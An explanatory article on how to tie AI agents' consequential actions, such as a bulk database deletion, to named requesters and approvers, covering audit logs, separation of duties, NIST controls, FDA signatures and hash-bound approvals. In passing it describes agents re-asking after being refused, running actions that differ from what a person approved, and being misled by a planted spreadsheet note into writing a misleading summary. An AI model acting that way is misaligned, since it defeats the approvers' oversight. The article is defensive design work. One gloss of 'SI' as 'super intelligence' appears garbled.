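# Authorization trails that link AI agents' consequential actions to named people

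## What an authorization trail records and why agents complicate it

An authorization trail is a set of linked records that traces an action in a computer system back to the people who authorized it. If money leaves an account or a file disappears, an auditor uses the trail to find out who permitted it, when, and on what information. Such trails are harder to keep when the action comes from an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Each request an agent makes to a tool, such as a shell command, a database query or a payment, is called a tool call. Many tool calls only read something, and nobody will ask who allowed them. The trail matters for consequential actions, those that are hard to reverse or that affect money, access rights, private data, other people or production systems (the live systems a business runs on).

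### The basic terms

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, for instance by checking a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization determines what that party may do. People often confuse the two. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to grant it, and that a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning which person gave it.

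*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a research survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), defines a permission as a unit of policy that allows one specific operation or kind of access. It defines an approval as an explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens what the agent may do. Unlike a permission, which can exist for years before anybody uses it, an approval is given by a particular person at a particular time. An audit log is the time-ordered record of what a system did, which investigators use to reconstruct events.

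### Dana, Sam and 412 supplier records

Dana, an analyst, asks an agent to "retire suppliers we no longer use". The agent searches the purchase history, works out which suppliers look unused, and proposes to delete 412 records from the production database and cancel three standing payments. Sam owns the supplier database.

A trail has to distinguish four parties here. Dana is the requester, who gave the agent its task. The agent is the executor, which sends the delete command. The approver is whoever permits this particular deletion. Sam would be the obvious choice, but many systems would ask Dana, just because Dana is at the keyboard, and some would ask nobody. The accountable owner is the named person who answers for the agent's deployment and its limits, whether or not they approve individual actions. That need not be Sam, who answers for the database and may never have heard of the agent.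 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, recommends giving each agent a persistent ID linked to a named owner who oversees the agent's setup and behavior.

One person can fill several of these roles, and in a small company often does. Organizations forbid some combinations as too risky under a rule called separation of duties, which stops anyone from both starting and approving a sensitive action. An organization can check whether someone approved their own request only if its records list the requester and approver separately.

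### What a typical log shows

Suppose the deletion goes through, and a week later Sam discovers that some of the 412 were seasonal suppliers whom the company pays every spring. Sam opens the database log. What it contains depends on which credential the agent used, and the same deletion could appear in any of these invented forms:

```
14:03:07  user=dana             DELETE  suppliers  rows=412  OK
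14:03:07  user=svc-automation   DELETE  suppliers  rows=412  OK
14:03:07  user=agent-purch-02   DELETE  suppliers  rows=412  OK
```

The entry with Dana's name appears when the agent runs on Dana's own access token, the string of characters that software presents to show that it may act for a user. This setup is convenient because Dana's account already has the access the agent needs, but it hides the agent in the logs. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) makes the strong claim that every downstream log will show the agent's action exactly as if the person had done it. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a blog post from Auth0, which sells identity software, describes the same effect, in which logs make it appear that user X did Y when an agent did it.

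Dana may take the blame for a deletion she never saw. An employee who did delete the records by hand can also claim that the agent did it, and the log has no evidence against the claim. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, which means having evidence good enough that a person cannot credibly deny an action. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents running on local user accounts can impersonate the user, which undermines non-repudiation.

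The entry with `svc-automation` comes from a shared service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, so the entry doesn't include anyone's name. If three agents share the account, their actions all look the same in the log, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

Giving the agent its own identity, as in the last entry, is clearly better because Sam can see that an agent deleted the records. But the entry may still not lead to Dana. If an agent serves a whole department, its actions can't be traced to the person who requested them unless someone also records whom it was working for on each task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists this missing record as one of three causes of "principal attribution failure", in which investigators find the agent at fault but cannot connect it to an accountable person or organization. The other two are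 shared credentials and an identity system that never properly linked the agent's ID to anyone.

### Who authorized the deletion?

Even a log entry that read "agent-purch-02, on behalf of Dana" would show only who made the request. Several people could be said to have authorized the deletion, but the case for each is weak.

Dana asked the agent to retire suppliers. She may have meant for it to mark them inactive, and she did not mention payments. An administrator, perhaps years ago, gave Dana's account the right to delete supplier records, but that right was meant for Dana to use with her own judgment. Whoever deployed the agent may have set a standing rule, a permission given in advance for a whole class of actions, that lets it change the database without asking. Sam, who owned the records, did not know about any of this.

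Perhaps the agent did stop and ask, and Dana clicked "approve". Then an approval exists, and a good trail would hold it. But if the screen said only "Allow database operation?", the click is poor evidence that Dana weighed the loss of 412 records, or even knew the number. A trail can prove that a named person approved something without showing that the person judged it. NIST makes a related point about frequent requests: users who get into the habit of clicking "allow" to keep their work moving weaken the accountability that the click was meant to provide. (This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests.)

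Sam cannot tell from the three log entries above which of these accounts is true, because the entries record only an operation and its result. According to Auth0's post, an investigator would also need to know who initiated the action, how the delegation happened, which permission the agent used, and what approvals occurred. Auth0 sells products that log this information, but the list applies whether or not an organization buys them.

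### What agents change

Credential sharing is an old problem, as NIST's post notes. A nightly script that runs on a shared service account leaves the same anonymous entry in the log. But somebody wrote the script's delete command, and in a well-run company somebody else read it before it went live, so an investigator can find people who chose that action and can explain it. No person wrote the command that deleted Sam's records, because the agent composed it.

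This problem is central to Zhou and Zhang's account. Users typically state a goal, and the agent chooses specific operations as it gathers information. Different ways of reaching the same goal can involve different resources and have different effects, so permission for one does not necessarily cover another. For example, an agent could "retire" 412 suppliers by marking them inactive or by deleting them, but only the first is easy to undo. A finished task is therefore no evidence that the agent stayed within what the user had authorized. The plan is also often incomplete when the user hands over authority. Dana could not have approved the list of 412 suppliers when she typed her request, because the list did not exist yet.

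Conventional access controls tend to be too coarse to make up for this. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* observes that a network rule letting an agent reach the payments system does not specify which payments it may make. In Dana's case, the rule would allow the agent to cancel three hundred standing payments as well as three.

Zhou and Zhang raise two further difficulties. First, what an agent reads while it works can inform a decision without authorizing it. If the agent finds a note in an old spreadsheet saying that anything from before 2022 can go, the note may be useful evidence about which suppliers are dormant, but it is an approval only if the person who wrote it had the authority to give one. Second, conditions can change between the approval and the effect. If Sam approves the deletion on Friday and a supplier on the list sends an invoice on Saturday,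 Sam might no longer allow it. When the agent runs the queued command on Sunday, the records will still contain a genuine approval.

The steps may also pass through other agents. Dana's agent might hand the three payments to a finance agent, which calls a banking tool. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, and B uses a third-party skill (a reusable package of instructions and code) that calls an outside service. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task or that the software chose the skill while running. O'Reilly's article describes the result as an action that is "traceable to a system but not to a decision". Its author is developing a protocol to close this gap and so has some interest in the gap looking large, but *Auditable Agents* gives much the same description. One proposed remedy is the delegation token, a signed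 credential that records who passed authority to whom.

Agents are also fast. A database can delete 412 rows in less time than a person takes to read one. If Sam spent ten seconds on each supplier, reviewing the list would take over an hour, and this is only one request from one analyst. Either the agent waits, Sam approves the batch without reading all of it, or the company writes a rule and stops asking for approval.

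### How common the gap is, and what closing it costs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls to a system that pass authentication but that nobody can attribute to a task a human authorized. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This figure suggests that complete tracing is the exception. It does not support the paper's inference that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three quarters of deployments. A company that can trace every agent in its cloud systems but not those on its developers' laptops has some accountability, yet it falls into the other 72%. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries issued joint guidance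 on adopting agents. The announcement by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) names accountability gaps among the new risks.

Tying every action to a named person also reduces privacy. Flanagan is concerned that identifiers meant to establish trust in an agent could let different services piece together one person's activities. Instructions to an agent can reveal far more than a browsing history. Her example is a flight search that must accommodate a medical condition, stay under a certain price, and get the traveler to a job interview without the current employer finding out.

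Inside a company the conflict is milder, and her point about authorization without identity suggests a way to handle it. The bank needs to know that the agent may cancel those three standing payments, but not that Dana asked for it. The company can keep the link from the agent to Dana in its own records, available to an auditor but not to the bank.

### NIST's question and how far the project has come

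The most prominent official attempt to work on this began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It describes a possible project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. The paper consists largely of questions for industry, including how to ensure non-repudiation for agent actions and "binding back to human authorization". Other questions cover how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve something, and how agents can log their actions and intent so that nobody can tamper with the record unnoticed. The project would cover agents inside enterprises and at first exclude outside agents from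 untrusted sources. The center plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratories.

Comments closed on April 2. The listing for a November 10 conference talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. By then NIST had published the August post and, on October 27, a second one, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In mid-November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. "SI" stands for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI". The page listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", with a draft project description still to come.

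After about nine months, the project had produced explanatory material but no demonstration. Organizations can still use existing standards. NIST's August post recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them, and points to standards that can support this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also says that mature standards can already close the attribution failures it describes. With these standards, a company can record today that agent-purch-02 acted for Dana. Recording that Sam looked at a list of 412 suppliers and agreed to lose exactly those is harder, and documenting the agent's identity does not provide that evidence.

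## How approvals were tied to named people before agents

Banks, drug companies and software teams needed proof that a particular person had approved a particular action long before they used AI agents. Much of what they built still works when an agent sends the command. But some of it relies on a person carrying out the action, on the procedure being the same each time, or on requests arriving slowly enough for people to read them.

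### Two keys

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for protecting shared computers. The most relevant here is separation of privilege, which holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people, organizations or programs can hold the keys. When the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to get past the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, and so do nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

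Separation of duties applies the same idea to people's jobs, but the general principle also allows two programs to hold the keys. This becomes a problem with agents because if Dana holds one key and an agent that takes orders from Dana holds the other, the lock offers little protection against Dana.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. When several people share one principal, as with the `svc-automation` account, the system can trace an action to the account but not to a particular person. The glossary also defines a "prescript", a term that never caught on, as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment" about whether the access is needed. An approval request is a prescript in this sense, and it does not ensure that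 anyone uses that opportunity.

### Certified procedures

A two-key rule determines who must agree, but it doesn't limit what those people can then do to the data. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published a model that sets such limits. Military security at the time was mostly about who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about whether their records are correct, and that bookkeepers had long had ways to keep them correct.

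In the Clark-Wilson model, nobody edits important data directly. People run procedures, and someone has examined each procedure and certified that it leaves the data in a valid state. The system stores permissions as triples, which name a user, a procedure and the data that the user may change with it. Here is an invented version for the supplier database:

```
user   procedure            data
dana   propose_retirement   retirement requests
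sam    approve_retirement   retirement requests, supplier records
```

Dana cannot change a supplier record. She runs `propose_retirement`, which files a request. Sam runs `approve_retirement`, which might check for unpaid invoices, mark the supplier inactive, and write an entry to a log that nobody can edit. The log must hold enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct the operation. Someone also has to check the list of triples for separation of duties, since an administrator could otherwise let Dana run both procedures. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, so Sam could not certify a careless version of `approve_retirement` and then use it.

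Certification depends on the procedure staying fixed. An examiner can read `approve_retirement` once and know what it will do next month. A `DELETE` command that an agent composes on the spot is a new procedure that nobody has certified, and the agent might compose a different one for the same request tomorrow.

The model can accommodate an agent. Clark and Wilson required any procedure that accepts unreliable input, such as figures a clerk types in, to convert it into valid data or reject it. The agent's list of 412 suppliers can enter the same way. The company gives the agent the right to run `propose_retirement` and nothing else, and the certified procedures reject any supplier with an unpaid invoice, no matter who or what picked it. The agent cannot delete anything, because no procedure deletes. It also cannot do anything the procedures' designers didn't foresee, which removes much of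 the reason for using an agent. The seasonal suppliers would probably pass every automatic check in October, when they have no invoices outstanding, so the company still needs Sam to recognize them.

### The NIST controls

Auditors today usually work from lists of controls. One prominent list, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalog that US federal agencies must draw on and many companies adopt by choice. It leaves blanks for each organization to fill in, such as which commands need two approvers. The latest release, from August 2025, did not change the wording of the controls discussed here.

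Agents already fall under the catalog, because its access rules cover both users and "processes acting on behalf of users". NIST also warns that when software runs with more rights than the person using it, that person may indirectly gain rights that nobody assigned to them, which is especially relevant to agents. For example, if Dana's own account cannot delete suppliers but the agent's account can, Dana can delete them by asking the agent to do it.

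**Separation of duties (AC-5)** requires an organization to document which duties it will divide between people and to set access rights to match, so that abuse is difficult for one person acting alone. NIST says the people who administer access should not also control the audit function. If Sam grants access to the supplier database, someone else should manage its logs. An agent that can change permissions should not be able to edit the logs either.

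Violations can also span several systems, and agents increase this risk because they move between systems easily. The purchasing software might stop Dana from approving suppliers she proposed, and the payment software might stop her from releasing payments she entered. An agent with broad access to both could create a supplier in one and pay it from the other without failing either system's checks.

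**Dual authorization (AC-3(2))** is stricter than separation of duties because two authorized individuals must approve a command before it runs. If Dana proposes the deletion, Sam's approval would no longer be enough, and a second person, perhaps the head of purchasing, would also have to approve it. The catalog has versions of this control for destroying backups and deleting audit records, and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

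In principle, dual authorization works the same way for agents, because it applies to the approvers regardless of who executes the command. But it assumes that requests arrive at a human pace. Two people, rather than one, would have to read the list of 412 suppliers, and the agent could have another list ready before they finished.

**Content of audit records (AU-3).** Each record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. The entry showing that agent-purch-02 deleted 412 suppliers lacks only a source, such as a network address, which is easy to add. An auditor could argue that Sam, as approver, is also "associated with the event", but NIST's explanation of the identity item mentions only user and process identifiers and filenames. A company could therefore keep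 logs that pass an audit and still not know who approved the deletion. An optional enhancement lets organizations record more, including which access rule applied and which individual was using a group account.

The catalog is less strict about records that cross company boundaries. NIST observes that the first system often records who made a request, while later systems record only that it came from an authorized person. The bank, for example, could record only that Dana's three standing payments came from an authorized person.

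**Non-repudiation (AU-10).** An organization must have "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed certain actions. NIST's examples include approving a purchase request. The wording in parentheses is sensible for ordinary software, but proof that an agent deleted records on Dana's behalf doesn't show that Dana decided to delete them. The company needs evidence that the agent sent the command and separate evidence that a person approved it.

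The enhancements to this control come closer to solving Sam's problem. They link information to whoever produced it, check that nobody has altered it before review, keep the reviewer's credentials with it, and check again before release that it still matches what the reviewer saw. The checks can use a cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does. Sam's approval could carry the checksum of the list of 412 suppliers. The database would compute the checksum again just before the deletion. If the agent had added a 413th supplier, the codes would differ and the database would stop the deletion. This is an example of binding, a technical link that makes an approval valid only for the exact action the person approved.

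NIST wrote the final check for information moving between security domains. Using it for a database command goes beyond that purpose but requires no change to the mechanism. The check does not detect changes outside the list, so if a supplier sends an invoice after Sam approves, the checksum still matches.

### What a signature must show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ties approvals to people through 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). The rule sets the conditions under which the agency treats an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one. It covers records that FDA regulations require, so it probably wouldn't apply to Dana's supplier database, but it is a good model for that kind of database.

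Each signature must belong to one individual, and nobody else may ever reuse it. The organization verifies that person's identity before issuing it. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can cut it out and attach it to another record "by ordinary means".

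The meaning of a signature is the part that ordinary logs most often lack. In the supplier case, Dana could sign as author of the request and Sam as approver of the deletion, so an investigator would not have to guess what either had agreed to. A colleague who had only checked the list for duplicates could sign for review without appearing to authorize anything.

Part 11 also requires an audit trail of when people create, modify or delete records, and changes must not obscure earlier information. A log entry that reads `rows=412` would not meet this requirement, because it gives the number of deleted suppliers but not what their records contained.

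All of this assumes a human signer. An agent cannot hold a signature of its own under Part 11, and if it signs with Dana's password, it breaks the rule that only the genuine owner may use a signature. Part 11 makes such misuse harder by requiring at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. But when someone signs several records in one continuous session, only the first signing needs every component. Later signings need just one, provided that only that person can use it. If Dana signs in and leaves an agent running in her session with a saved password, the system may be unable to tell whether she or the agent made the later signatures.

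The rule also doesn't set a minimum reading time. The closest it comes to addressing the quality of a decision is requiring that the system's users have the education, training and experience for their tasks. Organizations must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions under their signatures. Those policies give Sam a reason to read the list but provide no evidence afterwards that Sam did, and people can sign off without a real review whether or not an agent is involved.

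### Reviewing changes before they go live

When a software team changes a production system, an engineer usually submits the change as text, automated tests run on it, and at least one other engineer reads and approves it before it goes live. On GitHub, a site where many companies store and review code, the proposed change is called a pull request.

This routine suits agents better than most older controls because the agent's code stays the same while people read it. Dana's agent could use it for the deletion too. Instead of improvising a command, the agent would write a script that lists all 412 supplier numbers and submit it to Sam, who would read the same commands that later run.

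Requiring a person's approval can cause delays. By default, GitHub treats its coding agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor to an open source project. When Copilot submits a change, the automated workflows that test it don't run until a person clicks a button to approve them, because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove this step, since waiting for approval slows down testing. Using the setting replaces a series of approvals by named people with one standing rule.

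### Acting first and explaining afterwards

Break-glass access, named after the pane in front of a fire alarm, lets a person bypass the usual controls in an emergency when there is no time to wait for a reviewer. A doctor might need the records of an unconscious patient who isn't assigned to her. The system lets her in under her own name, alerts a supervisor and logs what she opens. Someone later reviews whether the emergency was real.

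The equivalent in NIST's catalog is the audited override (AC-3(10)). The organization decides in advance which roles may use it and under what conditions, such as a threat to human life or to the organization's critical functions.

A break-glass action leaves a trail with a name and perhaps a reason, but no prior approval. The deterrent is that people expect to have to explain themselves, which works only if the log survives. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of controls that record a breach instead of preventing it. They point out that a clever attacker can undo damage to data and erase the internal record of tampering, whereas forcing open a flimsy filing cabinet leaves visible damage. NIST suggests storing logs on a separate system and requiring two people to delete them, which addresses this weakness.

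If a fraudster changes a supplier's bank details, Sam might reasonably use break-glass access, an emergency override, to stop a payment at 2 a.m. Giving the agent the same power would be much riskier, because it would not have to justify its decision to a manager afterwards and could use the override forty times before anyone reviewed the first use. Break-glass access depends on emergencies being rare and on a person deciding that one is happening. A company could instead let the agent raise the alarm and prepare the cancellation, but leave the override to Sam or whoever is on call.

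### Whether Dana may approve what her own agent proposes

Suppose the company requires a second person to approve bulk deletions, and its software enforces this by checking that the requester and the approver are different. Dana gives the agent the task, the agent submits the deletion under its own identity, and Dana clicks "approve". The software allows the deletion because `agent-purch-02` and `dana` are different identities. The separate identity that made the agent visible in the log also lets Dana bypass separation of duties. To prevent this, the software has to compare the approver with the person who gave the agent its task.

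GitHub already does something like this for code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, a user's own approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve it. An earlier version of GitHub's instructions is more explicit that the rule covers the person who asked Copilot for the change.

Dana's review is useful because she didn't write the command and knows best what she meant by "retire". She might notice that the agent is about to delete records she wanted marked inactive. But separation of duties also guards against dishonesty. If Dana wanted to remove a supplier who had complained about her, she could tell the agent to do it and then approve the result. If a colleague had to carry out the deletion, she would need an accomplice, who might refuse or report her. An agent might refuse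 too, but the company can't rely on that. Dana could also be deceived if she depends on the agent's summary, because a misleading note in a spreadsheet could fool the agent into writing a misleading summary.

A workable rule is that using an agent should never reduce the number of people who must agree to an action. If Dana may delete her own draft without asking anyone, she may approve her agent's deletion of it. If the company would want Sam's agreement before Dana deleted 412 suppliers by hand, it needs Sam's agreement when her agent proposes the same deletion. Dana also cannot give her agent authority she lacks. If she has no right to cancel standing payments, her approval should not let the agent cancel them.

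A model can also take the second person's place. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot can submit approvals that count toward a repository's required number. The feature is off by default, and an approval lapses if someone adds new code. If a team turns it on and requires only one approval, a developer's change could go live without another person reading it.

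Using a model as the second approver would not meet NIST's standard for dual authorization, which calls for two individuals, and a model cannot sign under Part 11. NIST's chain-of-custody rules do accept automated reviewers, where the record shows that only approved review software did the checking. A company can log a model's approval on that basis, as long as it doesn't count the model as the second person.

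## What an approval record must contain

Suppose a company's software correctly sends a deletion to Sam for approval because Dana started the task, and Sam approves it. When an auditor asks about the deletion a year later, Sam has changed jobs, the agent runs on a newer model, and nobody remembers what was on the screen. The auditor has to rely on the approval record, the stored evidence of who approved what, when, on what information and under which rule.

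### Sam's record, field by field

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Requester | Who gave the agent the task, and whether that person also approved the result |
| Approver and authentication | Who permitted the deletion, and how hard it would have been for someone else to do so in Sam's name |
| Agent and version | Which software proposed the deletion, and where else the same fault might exist |
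| Tool call and arguments | Exactly which suppliers Sam allowed the agent to delete |
| Screen | What information Sam had |
| Rule | Why the request went to Sam, and whether the company's policy was sensible |
| Decision | Whether Sam approved or refused |
| Time and expiry | Whether the approval came before the deletion and was still valid |
| Result | What the database actually did |

The record must include how Sam authenticated, because a name alone is weak evidence that Sam approved the action. If Sam logged in with a password that morning and left the computer unlocked, anyone passing the desk could have clicked "approve". Impersonating Sam is harder if the approval requires a passkey, a cryptographic key kept on Sam's device and unlocked with a fingerprint or PIN.

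The agent's version should cover its model, instructions and tools, since a change to any of them could change which suppliers it picks. If the agent had passed part of the task to another agent, the record would need a link to that agent too. The tool call should include all 412 supplier numbers, not just the row count. The rule also needs a version number, because companies rewrite their rules. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the payments company ChainIT, describes versioned rule sets that let a later reviewer tell which one produced a decision.

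The screen field should hold the exact text shown and its source. If the agent wrote the text, Sam approved the agent's description of the deletion, which may be wrong. The wording can also affect what people approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the actual tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted monitor's records instead of the agent's paraphrase.

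The company should also record refusals. If Sam refused a request at 13:40 and approved a reworded version at 13:58, the approval record alone would not show that the agent had asked again after being refused.

The result is different from the other fields because it doesn't exist yet when Sam decides, so Sam cannot sign it. The database has to report it afterwards, in an entry with the same approval number. The finished record might look like this, with an invented hash (a checksum of the call) and most of the supplier list omitted:

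```json
{
  "approval_id": "apr-20931",
  "requester": "dana",
  "approver": {"id": "sam", "authenticated_by": "passkey"},
  "agent": {"id": "agent-purch-02", "version": "4.1.0"},
  "call": {
    "tool": "supplier_db.delete",
    "arguments": {
      "database": "production",
      "supplier_ids": ["S-0017", "S-0042", "(410 more)"]
    }
  },
  "call_hash": "9b1e...",
  "screen": {
    "text": "Permanently delete 412 suppliers from production. View list",
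    "written_by": "approval-service",
    "shown_at": "2026-10-16T13:58:32Z"
  },
  "rule": "bulk-delete-needs-data-owner, version 3",
  "decision": "approved",
  "decided_at": "2026-10-16T13:58:41Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-16T14:13:41Z",
  "result": {
    "reported_by": "supplier_db",
    "executed_at": "2026-10-16T14:03:07Z",
    "call_hash": "9b1e...",
    "rows_deleted": 412
  }
}
```

A company would probably have to build much of this itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audits ten runtimes, the software frameworks in which developers build and run agents, and reports that none produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags, which anyone with write access could change. Whoever builds the fuller record also has to decide who may read it, since it shows what Dana and Sam were doing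 minute by minute.

### A draft format for evidence of consent

*Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026), an Internet-Draft, is the most detailed proposal for a shared format. It extends OAuth, a widely used protocol that lets a person give one piece of software limited access to their account on another. In OAuth, an authorization server asks the person for consent and then issues an access token for the service that the software wants to use. Normally the server keeps its own record of the consent, which the service never sees. The draft would put evidence of the consent into the token.

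Liu and colleagues submitted the draft as individuals, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, has not adopted it. The draft expires on December 25, 2026 unless someone updates it.

For Sam's approval, the evidence would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "id": "urn:uuid:f81d4fae-...",
  "user_confirmation": {
    "displayed_content": "Permanently delete 412 suppliers from production",
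    "user_action": "button_click",
    "timestamp": 1792159121
  },
  "as_signature": "eyJhbGci..."
}
```

The timestamp counts seconds since the start of 1970, and this one is 13:58:41 on October 16, 2026. The server produces the evidence in these steps:

1. The agent asks for a token and includes an empty evidence object to show that it wants evidence.
2. The server shows Sam a description of the operation and waits for an answer.
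3. The server records the exact text it displayed, what Sam did to confirm, and the time.
4. It copies the `id` and the whole `user_confirmation` object, and nothing else, into a new JSON object.
5. It converts that object to canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the same data as bytes.
6. It signs those bytes with its private key, stores the signature in `as_signature`, and puts the evidence in the token.

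A service that receives the token can repeat steps 4 and 5 and check the signature with the server's public key. If someone had changed "412" to "12", the bytes would differ and the check would fail.

Recording the displayed text improves on ordinary logs, but the signature covers only the `id` and the three confirmation fields. Sam's identity is in a separate token field, `sub`, and the agent's is in another, `act`. A second signature covers the whole token and protects both identities as long as the evidence stays inside it. The draft also lets people extract the evidence and verify it separately. The company should keep the whole signed token, because the extracted evidence alone can prove that someone confirmed the deletion at 13:58:41 but not that it was Sam.

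The tool call isn't among the signed confirmation fields either. "Permanently delete 412 suppliers" would be a true description of many different lists.

Another field outside the inner signature is an optional rating of how much the system interpreted the person's words, from "none" to "high". In the draft's examples, "transfer $100 to account X" needs no interpretation, while "plan my trip to Tokyo" needs a lot. Dana's "retire suppliers we no longer use" would presumably rate medium or high. An investigator would want to see that rating because the mistake began with the agent's reading of "retire".

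The draft defines user confirmation as an explicit action, such as clicking "Allow", but its recommended values for `user_action` include `implicit_consent`, which it never defines. A server could therefore sign a record of "confirmation" for somebody who did nothing. A company that adopts the format should reject this value for consequential actions. The field also accepts any text, and the draft's examples include `confirmed_via_button_click`, which isn't on the recommended list. An auditor who searches for `button_click` might therefore miss some clicks.

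The largest limit is that the server must be trusted, because it runs the consent screen and holds the signing key. A compromised server could invent Sam's approval and give it a valid signature. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding signatures from the user's side, or independent auditing of consent, where a deployment needs stronger proof.

### Binding the approval to one call

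A passkey can supply that signature from the user's side. It can also bind the approval to a single action if the thing Sam signs is a hash of the call:

h = H(canonical(call))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Sam's device signs h, and the database checks h against the command just before the deletion, as it would with a checksum of the list alone.

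The canonical form matters because the same call can be written in several ways. `{"id":17,"table":"suppliers"}` and `{"table":"suppliers","id":17}` contain the same data but have different hashes. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) points out that without one fixed encoding, equivalent requests can fail to match, and people can also disagree about what someone authorized. The usual canonical form for JSON sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and sets one format for numbers.

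Small deviations from canonical form can make a valid approval fail verification. Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents writes decimal numbers in Python's style, and Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would hash differently in a verifier written in another language. Rejecting a valid approval is a nuisance, but it is safer than accepting an invalid one. Canonical form is especially useful for evidence that people check long afterwards with different software. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online shopping requires it for signed purchase approvals, which companies store as evidence of consent, but not for ordinary requests, which they verify on arrival.

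Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that works this way, on a separate machine from the agent. It stores the proposed call, writes the approval screen from that call, and sends the screen to the person's phone, which signs the hash along with the approval's ID and a random number. The gateway then runs the stored call. If the agent retries with different arguments, the gateway rejects them. In scripted tests, attempts to change the arguments after approval or reuse an old approval always failed against this gateway and always succeeded against a design in which the person approved the whole session. As Kodathala and colleagues say, this result is unsurprising, but many developers don't have this protection. Of the eight approval mechanisms in existing runtimes that the team could test for this protection, three fully tied the approval to the arguments, one did so partly, and four let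 the arguments change after approval.

Sam's approval also has to stop working after one use. Suppose Sam notices the mistake and restores the 412 suppliers from a backup. If the agent's task is still in a queue, the agent may try again and delete them a second time, because Sam's approval is genuine and covers exactly that call.

The usual defense is a nonce, a random number that the system accepts only once. In the scheme from Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, a gateway keeps the set N of nonces it has already seen and accepts an approval with nonce n and time t only if

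n ∉ N and t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max.

The signed data has to include both n and t, or someone could attach a fresh nonce to an old approval. The company should also keep N where restoring the suppliers from backup won't overwrite it, because that would erase the evidence that the agent had used the approval. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar weakness in five of the mechanisms they tested, where rolling an agent's run back to an earlier state made a used approval valid again.

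The time limits set when the approval expires. Sam's lasts 15 minutes, so an agent that ran the command two days later would need a new one. A short expiry reduces the chance that circumstances change between the approval and the deletion, but a supplier could still send an invoice in those 15 minutes. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest including a hash of the relevant context in what the system authorizes. Here, that could be a version number for each supplier's record. The database would check the version numbers in the same step as the deletion, so a new invoice would cancel the approval. On a busy database, though, Sam might have to approve the list several times before one approval lasted long enough to use.

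### When the action that runs is not the one Sam approved

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) is named for cases in which software runs an action that differs from the one a person approved, without asking again. Wang, a researcher at Fudan University, tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on harmless tasks with no attacker. Wang set up the test environments to expose such gaps, so the reported rates don't show how often they occur in ordinary use. The paper is a working draft and covers only one product.

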